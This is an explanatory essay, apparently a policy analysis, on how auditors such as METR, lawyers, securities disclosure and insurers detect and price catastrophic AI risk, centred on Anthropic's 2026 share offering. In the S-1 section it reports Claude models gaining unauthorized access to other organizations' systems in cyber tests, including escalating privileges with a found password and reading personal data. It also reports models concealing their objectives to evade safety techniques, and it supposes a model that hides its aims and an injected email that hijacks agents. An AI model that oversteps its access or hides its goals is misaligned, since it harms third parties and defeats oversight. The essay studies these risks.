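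The other document was METR's own estimate of the acceleration. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public benchmark analysis is therefore much stronger evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling, and METR's confidence in a doubling rests partly on evidence it couldn't publish.

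Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the two documents that wasn't already public. It let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

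That reason is hard to dismiss, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But a company with competitors also has a commercial motive to redact, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions that risk justifies. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

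*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies the analysis of bottlenecks as one of the missing pieces. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The public therefore has one of METR's most worrying conclusions without the analysis behind it.

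Readers know about the gap only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose it. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An auditor without that right might have had to publish the same conclusions and let readers assume that the published evidence was complete.

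Developers don't always redact this heavily. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The November assessment, however, dealt with how Anthropic improves its models, which is closer to its trade secrets.

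### Was METR independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered no in September, before the two November documents came out. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Accountants generally have a conflict, for example, if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

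Auditors' dependence on developers for access seems to be a bigger problem than money. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and a company might refuse further access to an evaluator that embarrasses it.

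METR has still criticized Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. Some of that evidence came from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

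A captured auditor would probably not publish that. In both cases, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. METR may well have been right, but Gyges could reasonably reply that this was the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic.

METR seems to have reached its conclusions fairly independently, but it had much less independence in what it could see and publish. Paying METR from a central fund would do little to change that. Somebody outside the company would need a right to see the full evidence, which is a reason to involve a public body that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz, who praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, suggests Congress should ask for the unredacted report.

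### Licensed certifiers

One proposal is for governments to license the auditors. The state would set the safety outcomes, and private "independent verification organizations" would compete to certify that developers meet them. Weil traces the idea to legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets," and to policy writer Dean Ball. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters think private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster than a legislature can.

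CSIS also recommends licensing these organizations, to give insurers the information about customers' AI that they now lack.

Connecticut has gone furthest, with a 2026 AI law that sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organizations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. California's SB 813, which failed, would have given certified developers a shield from injury lawsuits. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed organizations that report to federal overseers, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

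A lenient certifier is worth more to a vendor when its certificate gives more legal protection. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of winning $10 million from the vendor of a hospital's scheduling agent. If a certificate persuades some juries that the vendor was careful, and so cuts the chance to 40%, it saves the vendor $2 million on average. A certificate that completely shielded the vendor from liability would save $6 million. The patient could still answer a certificate that served only as evidence by showing that nobody had tested the agent on heart symptoms, but might have no chance to do so against a complete shield.

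Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their certifiers under all of these laws and bills. Competition would favor the most lenient certifiers, as it did when sellers of securities shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A shield would make this worse, because a developer would have a reason to take only the precautions that earn the certificate, even if others would prevent more harm.

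Supporters reply that the state could revoke the license of any organization that grades too easily. Weil doubts this would work, because a government able to second-guess the certifiers' technical judgments would have little need of them. Gujarat's experience partly supports Weil, since the state could ban dishonest auditors, yet most of the false reports still went through.

But the back-checks suggest an answer to Weil. Engineering colleges repeated the readings and the researchers compared the numbers, so the Gujarat regulator didn't need to become an expert in sampling smoke. An AI licensing body could likewise hire one certifier to repeat another's tests, at least where the tests produce comparable scores. With no more than five certifiers in Connecticut, though, they might be reluctant to expose one another's mistakes. The licensing body could also assign certifiers to companies, but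 unless certification were compulsory, a company assigned a strict one could go without.

Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance and having the insurers do the verifying or hire the verifiers. An insurer that accepts a careless assessment has to pay the resulting claims. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories for this reason. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil argues that this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. A frontier model could hurt people who never bought it, so its customers have less reason to insist on a strict test.

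A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, as companies did with cyber insurance, but that insurer would lose money if it misjudged ordinary claims. The risk of loss is a much weaker deterrent for catastrophes, because the insurer never pays more than the policy's limit. Weil accepts that in the most extreme cases insurers have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and add public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

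## What did Anthropic's share offering disclose about catastrophic risk?

Anthropic controlled how much of METR's evidence the public could read. It had less control over what to disclose when it began selling shares to the public, because US law requires a company to tell buyers in a prospectus what could go wrong and lets them sue if the prospectus misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains that prospectus. It is a rare public document that involves a frontier developer's lawyers, auditor and insurance.

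The sale was completed within a month and grew during that time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. The next day, Anthropic (2026) raised this to 980 million shares at $83. That brought in a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks then bought another 147 million shares, and the offering closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026), worth $93.5 billion at the offer price.

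### Who answers for the prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact or left out a material fact that should have been included. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

| Who | What they answer for under Section 11 | Main defense |
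|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The whole document | Almost none, if it was materially false |
| Directors, and officers who signed | The whole document | They investigated reasonably |
| The banks | The whole document, up to the value of the shares each one sold | They investigated reasonably |
| The auditor | The financial statements it audited | It audited them properly |
| Outside counsel | Normally nothing | None needed |

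Outside counsel help draft the warnings, known as risk factors, yet they have the least exposure to liability under Section 11. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini would word a warning about the end of civilization. In a share offering, the lawyers usually give the banks a private letter stating that nothing they saw led them to believe the document was misleading. The letter resembles an accountant's limited assurance, and its value also depends on how thoroughly the lawyers looked.

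Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counts 22 banks on the cover of the offering document, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. A bank that sold a tenth of the shares could in theory owe investors up to $9.4 billion, so it has good reason to question managers and ask for documents. But a bank probably can't repeat a test of whether a model would help build a weapon. It can ask for another paragraph of warnings, which costs almost nothing and is unlikely to make investors sue.

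The auditor doesn't vouch for anything Anthropic wrote about the safety of its models. It also isn't liable under Section 11 for the third-quarter results, because those were unaudited. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a company to change its prospectus, but according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

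### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop or run it without enough safeguards. The same sentence names misuse, replication, weapons and a high degree of autonomy as the main dangers, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that some people inside the company share the concern.

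Anthropic also warned that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it, because Claude models write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

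Some of the disclosures described past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

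The lawyers had reason to include these incidents, because a company that warns its models "could" break into other people's systems takes a legal risk if it leaves out the times they did. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's investors sue over a risk factor that described misuse of users' data as something that could happen, when it already had. The Supreme Court took up the case and then dismissed it without a decision.

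Anthropic told investors that for a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity, Nolan reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the industry may also lack the expertise. A lack of expertise matters even for disasters small enough for insurers to cover.

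Anthropic also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage," according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Trout and colleagues had already argued that ordinary insurance can't cover such losses, but they had an interest in new kinds of insurance. As a buyer of insurance, Anthropic doesn't have the same interest, although a company writing a prospectus has its own reason to emphasize risks.

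The filing also covers more ordinary losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) lists an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, uncapped indemnities, and the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for.

Anthropic can afford the settlement, since it had about $131 billion on hand, according to the filing as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The potential cost of the copyright indemnities in its standard terms is harder to estimate. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. If authors or publishers sued 1% of those customers and each case cost $5 million, Anthropic would owe about $600 million. A single court ruling against the model's outputs could lead to many such cases at once.

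### A threshold crossed during the sale

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it wrote for itself, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." On 2 November, a week after the first filing, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, Rijo reports. On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

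Liability under Section 11 depends on whether a registration statement was misleading on the day it took effect, which in this case was 18 November. If Anthropic had decided by then that it was over the threshold but had left "may imminently" in the document, investors could have made the same complaint as Facebook's investors did.

That gave Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to correct the phrase, though perhaps not the only one. METR's estimate was public by then, and Anthropic's view may have changed. Investors got a firmer statement than the public got in August, when Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at less than double.

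### Why the accounts can leave out a catastrophe

A reader could learn a lot about Anthropic's computing contracts from the financial statements alone, without reading the risk factors. Rijo puts the purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion. These statements would not normally include a figure for a disaster that a model might cause, and the auditor would have no reason to object to the omission.

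US accounting rules sort uncertain losses by how likely they are. A company records a probable loss if it can reasonably estimate the amount and the event behind the loss had happened by the date of the accounts. If a loss is only "reasonably possible," meaning more than remote but less than likely, the company describes it in a note and gives an estimate or explains why it can't. For a remote loss, it normally discloses nothing, except for some guarantees. The table applies these rules to two invented cases.

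| What has happened | Copyright claim | Pandemic caused with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Nothing in the accounts | Nothing in the accounts |
| The harm has occurred, and the company might have to pay | Authors sue and either side could win: a note | People are ill and experts dispute the model's role: a note |
| The company will probably have to pay | Lawyers expect $1 billion to $2 billion, with no figure more likely than another: $1 billion recorded, and a note on the rest | Nobody can estimate the damages: still only a note |
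| The amount is settled | $1.5 billion recorded | The company may not survive to reach this stage |

The rules, which aren't specific to AI, keep managers from inventing losses to make a later year look better. They work well enough for copyright but fail for rare disasters, because a loss must be likely enough to be recorded, whatever its size. For example, a developer might have an 80% chance of losing a $1.5 billion copyright case over books it has already copied, an expected loss of $1.2 billion. It might also have a 1% chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, with damages of $10 million for each death, an expected loss of $10 billion. The accounts would record $1.5 billion for the copyright case and nothing for the epidemic, even though the epidemic's expected loss is more than eight times as large.

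The law on risk factors is more sensible than the accounting rules, because courts weigh an uncertain event's probability together with its size when deciding whether it is material. A small chance of an enormous loss can therefore require a warning, so Anthropic's lawyers could hardly ignore a danger that its accountants could leave out.

Auditors also depend on lawyers for much of what they know about possible losses. An auditor asks a client's outside counsel about lawsuits, and counsel answer cautiously, partly to protect privilege. Under a 1975 American Bar Association policy, lawyers generally call a loss probable or remote only when the answer is clear. They don't bring up claims that nobody has made yet unless the client has listed them. An auditor could therefore follow this whole procedure and never hear counsel's private view of a dangerous model.

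### What directors' insurance pays for

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for lawyers and settlements when investors sue a company's leaders. It usually covers the company too if the suit is about its shares. Anthropic warned of rising D&O costs, according to Sellers. Insurers that sell this cover can lose money if a prospectus is inaccurate.

Directors and officers (D&O) insurers don't have much at stake in whether a model kills anyone. D&O policies generally exclude claims for bodily injury, so they would cover a shareholder suit after a disaster but not a suit by the victims. An exclusion like Berkley's "absolute" AI clause could remove coverage for the shareholder suit as well.

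The insurance cover is also small compared with investors' possible losses. Suppose an undisclosed safety failure comes to light and the shares fall 30% below the offer price. If the buyers still held all their shares, they would have lost about $28 billion. A generous $500 million of D&O cover would pay less than 2% of that. Most securities suits settle for far less than investors' full losses, so the cover could pay a larger share of a settlement, but the insurer still has no more than $500 million at risk.

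### An admission or a disclaimer?

Some commentators treat the prospectus as a victory for disclosure law. Before the filing, the news site The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence until directors had to sign a statement about it and banks had to back it. Mills calls the prospectus unusually candid. The passages on insurance, the break-ins and the acceleration threshold support this view, since each gives a buyer a reason to hesitate.

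The law may have forced less disclosure than it seems, though. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. After that, a prospectus that ignored the subject would have been hard to defend. A developer whose leaders have never said such things faces less pressure to disclose the risk, and its lawyers may conclude that those leaders should stay silent.

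Anthropic's prospectus gave 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, to risk factors. The prospectus of SpaceX, which Ortutay describes as a rival, gave them 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes." If Mills is right, SpaceX's lawyers didn't go nearly as far under the same law a few months earlier, so the law leaves companies a lot of discretion over what to disclose.

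The length of a company's risk factors is by itself a poor measure of candor. By Mills' count, Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400, though few people worry that quantum computers will cause a global catastrophe.

Skeptics see the warnings mainly as protection for Anthropic. Congress protects companies from liability for forecasts that turn out wrong, but that protection doesn't apply to a first share offering. Courts can still reject a claim if the prospectus warned specifically about what went wrong. Because the prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity," an investor who lost money in an AI disaster would have trouble claiming not to have been warned.

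Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. The word "could" does not commit the company to a probability or an action. In the Fortune essay *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains a great deal of information for investors and very little for everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public.

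Despite the warnings, Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors may still have taken the warnings seriously, because a 10% chance of human extinction is no reason to prefer cash or another company's shares, which would become worthless too. The risk of a disaster that bankrupted Anthropic but left humanity alive should lower the price, but nobody can tell from one day's trading how much it did.

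The skeptics are mostly right that the warnings don't bind Anthropic, but plaintiffs could still use them against the company. If a model later helps someone start an epidemic, the victims' lawyers can cite the prospectus to argue that Anthropic foresaw the danger, which is part of proving negligence. Directors who signed it can't easily claim they were unaware of the danger. Insurers read these documents too. *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Liberty's head of cyber insurance called the passage "a signal."

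Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a model if tests showed a need for more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position, EconoTimes reports. The warning may make it easier for Anthropic to be careful, because shareholders who sue over a costly delay will have to explain why they bought shares after being told this could happen.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce that duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, that is about 24,100 shares. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so even shareholders who meet that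 threshold could not expect to outvote them.

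## Can these channels detect and act on catastrophic AI risk?

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, but lawyers, insurers and auditors might still help to prevent one. They would have to notice the danger, estimate how likely and how bad it is, and have enough reason to act. The same party won't always meet all three conditions. For example, a lawyer might read an alarming test result without knowing what it implies, and an insurer with an excellent model of epidemics might never hear about the test.

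| | Notice the danger | Estimate it | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside counsel | Often, if the client consults them | Only the legal exposure | Duty to the client, little to the public |
| Insurers | Rarely, from a questionnaire | Well for familiar disasters, badly for new ones | Only up to the policy's limit |
| Auditors | Yes, with good access | In part, since few methods are settled | Fees and reputation, which a rare disaster seldom threatens |

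### Who would notice?

A developer's lawyers often hear about a danger early, because managers consult them about safety frameworks, incident reports and possible lawsuits. The lawyers look hardest for dangers that a law names. SB 53 names expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, so a lawyer who reads that a model gave such help in a test knows that the result matters. But lawyers depend on the client to raise the subject, and professional rules seldom let them warn outsiders.

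Auditors can notice more if the developer gives them access. METR, for example, saw that Anthropic's research was speeding up more than the company's public risk report implied. An audit under the Illinois law should reveal whether a developer has broken a commitment in its framework, but it could miss a danger that the framework doesn't mention.

Of the three channels, insurers are the furthest from the models, and their industry's research mostly concerns other risks. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association report that contains the coverage table, sorts the risks of generative AI into seven groups, such as cybersecurity, ethics and workforce. None of the seven is about people losing control of an AI system. An appendix reprints an older list by Eling that does include "rogue AI," but the report covers only risks to businesses and states that societal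 risks need separate research. That scope is sensible for a report on business insurance, but an ordinary underwriter works within much the same limits.

### Nine criteria for an insurable risk

An insurer that notices a danger still has to decide whether it can sell cover for it. Baruch Berliner published the industry's well-known checklist for this in 1982, and Jia and colleagues applied its nine criteria to generative AI.

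| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell how random the failures are |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Bad code could disrupt many companies at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines and damaged reputations can be expensive |
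| Loss frequency | Enough claims to learn from | There is little data so far |
| Information | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check how companies manage AI |
| Premium | It covers the losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Limit | It is high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
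| Public policy | Society accepts insurance for this risk | Policies might pay for harmful or biased content |
| Law | The cover is legal and the rules are clear | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

The first five criteria are actuarial, meaning they concern the size and pattern of losses and what the insurer can know about them. Jia and colleagues found outright violations only among these five. In a summary of the report, they say three problems stand out: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap between insurer and customer. CSIS cites the same assessment but in one place lists loss frequency instead of average loss. This seems to be a mistake, since Jia and colleagues expect AI losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term.

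The paper calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a starting point for discussion. The ratings are also for everyday business risks, and a catastrophe would score worse on the same checklist. Insurers may soon see enough claims over false chatbot answers to learn from them, but they won't gain experience of AI-assisted epidemics that way. The worst-case loss is also far larger. Trout puts the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion loss would use up roughly 90% of it.

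A risk can fail some of the criteria and still be insurable. Insurers sell hurricane cover even though many customers may claim at once, and they can keep losses manageable by setting a limit on what they pay. But an insurer with a $300 million limit pays the same whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has little reason to find out which is more likely.

### When thousands of customers rely on one model

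The checklist covers risks mostly one at a time, but insurers must also consider how losses add up. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI mistake. The insurer pays $10 million in an average year. If the clinics' mistakes are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is below 1 in 500, so modest reserves are enough.

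If instead all the clinics use the same model and every mistake comes from a fault in it, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the hundredth. Its average loss is still $10 million a year, but it needs 50 times as much money on hand to survive the bad year. Insurers face this accumulation risk because so many companies rely on the same three developers.

A property insurer can limit its losses from one hurricane by selling policies in different regions. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in The Royal Gazette, points out that AI losses have no such boundaries. CSIS thinks no insurer has yet priced this danger credibly, and compares it to terrorism and pandemics.

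The insurer could spread its clinics evenly over three models, which would cut the cost of the worst single failure to about $333 million. It would first have to find out which models the clinics use, and many underwriters can't even tell whether a customer uses AI. The models may also share weaknesses. Gallagher Re argues that narrow tests push developers toward models that behave alike, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). If the same hidden instruction in an email could hijack agents built on all three models, spreading the clinics would help much less.

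Accumulation could also make insurers more useful as gatekeepers. The insurer whose 1,000 clinics use one model could lose $1 billion if the model fails, more than three times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. It therefore has a much better reason than any single clinic to ask how the developer tests its updates, and it could refuse to insure clinics that use an untested model. But an insurer that excludes such failures from its policies, as Trout and colleagues advise for now, can stop asking about the developer.

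### Models that insurers can't examine

Insurers can learn about a model only if someone they trust has tested it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re describes restricted release as a new category of frontier model. Global Reinsurance quotes him as saying that a model "cannot be meaningfully priced" if it cannot be independently evaluated, as may happen when developers keep the most capable models from the people insurers rely on to evaluate them.

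The warning is reasonable in general, but it fits Mythos Preview less well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model and published its findings. It also found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well on the same cyberattack tests, Risk & Insurance reports. Insurers therefore had some independent evidence about what the restricted model could do. They would have less evidence about a model that a developer uses only internally. METR, despite its access to Anthropic, never tried the company's unreleased models.

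Access alone wouldn't let an insurer set a price. Gallagher Re complains that the usual benchmarks measure accuracy under controlled conditions and that insurers can learn little about losses from them. The leading models score about 95% or more on some of these benchmarks, so an underwriter can't use the results to tell a safe customer from a risky one. Developers also train models on the test questions, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

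A high score can even indicate greater catastrophic risk. One of the benchmarks measures advanced scientific knowledge, which would make a model more useful both to a chemist and to someone trying to make a chemical weapon. An underwriter who gave discounts for high scores might charge less to insure the more dangerous model.

Specialist auditors can do better than this, but they also struggle to quantify the danger. When METR called the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models low, it could have meant a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. For a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion at the higher probability and $10 million at the lower one, which could decide whether an expensive safeguard is worth buying. Lawyers instead estimate how likely the client is to be sued and to lose.

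### What a safeguard is worth to each party

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer and its insurer manage to agree on those odds. The developer has $100 billion in assets and a policy with a $300 million limit. To make the case as favorable to insurance as possible, assume also that the policy covers this disaster and that a court would hold the developer liable for all of the damage.

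| | Most it could lose | Expected loss a year | Yearly value of halving the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Developer | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Insurer | $300 million | $300,000 | $150,000 |

A safeguard that halves the chance of a catastrophe for $20 million a year is worth buying for the developer. The insurer could require it as a condition of cover, but would risk losing the customer to a less demanding rival to save $150,000. If the safeguard costs $200 million a year, society still gains far more than it costs, but the developer would lose $150 million a year by buying it, because the developer could not pay for the other $900 billion of damage anyway.

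The insurer's row is probably too generous. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Many of the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers would fall under one of these exclusions, so the insurer's expected loss from them would be zero.

The figure in the developer's row may be too low, because it counts only what the company owns today. If investors value the company at $500 billion because they expect large profits, a catastrophe could cost its shareholders all of that. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would then be worth $250 million a year to them, enough to justify the $200 million safeguard. The company's managers might also want to avoid killing people, regardless of how much the deaths would cost shareholders.

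Trout doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem with frontier developers. In a 2025 article, Trout considered whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, but several startups quite possibly could not. Anthropic's ability to pay looked uncertain then, but it had about $131 billion on hand by the time it sold shares. By that measure the largest developers have substantial assets to lose, although a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion.

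Trout also thinks that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident, because they seem to believe that the winner of the race to build human-level AI will decide humanity's future. If Trout is right, this also counts against relying on insurance premiums, since an executive who would ignore a $20 billion liability would probably ignore a $10 million discount too. The same executive might still respond to an insurer's refusal to cover the company if the law made cover compulsory.

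Auditors and lawyers have even less money at stake. An audit firm worth $50 million would face an expected loss of $50,000 a year from this disaster, and only if the victims could sue it. Outside counsel normally owe the victims nothing. The calculation leaves out conscience, which may matter more for auditors and lawyers than for an insurance company. METR took no fee for examining Anthropic, and its staff presumably do the work because they are worried about the danger.

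### The case for expecting more from insurers

A defender of insurance could accept all these figures and still expect insurers to help. Insurers have long experience with very rare disasters. Life insurers plan for epidemics, and nuclear insurers once judged the chance of a serious accident more accurately than a government study did. Insurers could also reduce catastrophic risk without considering it, because the precautions that prevent ordinary claims may also prevent catastrophes.

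Suppose better monitoring of a developer's systems costs $2 million a year and prevents $3 million in ordinary claims from data theft and misbehaving agents. The insurer has good reason to require it. If the monitoring also happens to halve the chance of the $1 trillion disaster, society gets a $500 million benefit that the insurer never had to consider. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that no institution can insure against human extinction, but that insuring smaller disasters with similar causes may help to control that risk.

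This is most plausible for security. Locks and access logs that keep a criminal from stealing a model's weights will also hinder a terrorist, and limits on what an agent can do without approval help whether it has made a mistake or is pursuing a goal of its own. The overlap is smaller for a filter that blocks questions about making viruses. It might prevent no ordinary claims, and would be worth only $150,000 a year to the insurer. A model that behaves well for years while hiding its aims would also generate no claims during that time, so the insurer might lower its developer's premium.

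Competition already pushes developers to take precautions that prevent ordinary losses. Trout observes that a company has good reason to fix false answers, since customers notice them, while work on rare disasters brings no clear advantage over rivals. Trout supports this with a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased AI, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more." This result fits the incentives, but it is weak evidence that developers neglect catastrophes in particular, because the researchers may have been reacting to the wording.

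### What insurers did about terrorism

Terrorism has been one hard test of the other part of the argument, that insurers can handle rare disasters. Before September 2001, US insurers generally included terrorism in standard business policies at no extra charge, according to Trout. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers had kept this practice. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion in damage, and insurers paid $32.5 billion of it, more than they had paid for any previous event.

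Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. Many bank loans required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy. Trout and colleagues describe how this halted large construction projects and grounded airliners until the government stepped in.

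The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 committed the federal government to paying part of insurers' losses from a very large attack. Britain had set up a state-backed pool nine years earlier, after bombings in London. Trout and colleagues credit the American backstop with giving insurers the confidence to return to the market. They also call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, which makes sense because an insurer has less reason to prevent losses that the government will pay.

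Trout says that insurers entirely failed to foresee the 2001 attacks, and that governments and markets did no better. This is a little generous to insurers, who knew from the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center that terrorists might attack the building, though not how much an attack could cost. They learned to estimate the risk only after paying claims for the 2001 attacks, when specialist firms began to model terrorism. There is some evidence that insurers now charge different industries different prices for terrorism cover. Underwriters say they have little confidence in the models but prefer them to nothing.

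Insurers could do little to prevent terrorism by rewarding precautions, because the owner of an office tower can't stop a hijacked plane. An AI developer has far more control over its own model, so its insurer would have useful precautions to reward. The precedent is still worrying because insurers covered terrorism at no extra charge while it seemed remote, then withdrew the coverage when customers most needed it.

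Trout and colleagues fear that AI could go the same way. In their worst case, an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage leads insurers to withdraw and the economy to slow, at a cost of several trillion dollars. They base the size of this estimate on studies of cyberattacks. People who want to sell AI insurance also have a reason to stress what happens without it. Someone worried about AI might welcome a sudden slowdown in its use, but a slowdown after the disaster would not help the people already harmed.

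### What insurers did about COVID-19

Trout finds that life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well. They pay when people die, so they had long studied past epidemics, built models of how diseases spread, and held capital for a year with many more deaths than usual. European capital rules explicitly require insurers to consider pandemics.

Insurers of businesses did much worse. Many had sold business interruption cover, which replaces lost income when a company has to close, without expecting governments to close whole economies for months. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics and then lost in court. The UK Supreme Court largely sided with policyholders in 2021, though most American courts sided with insurers. Cyber insurers also paid more than they expected, because criminals took advantage of employees working from home.

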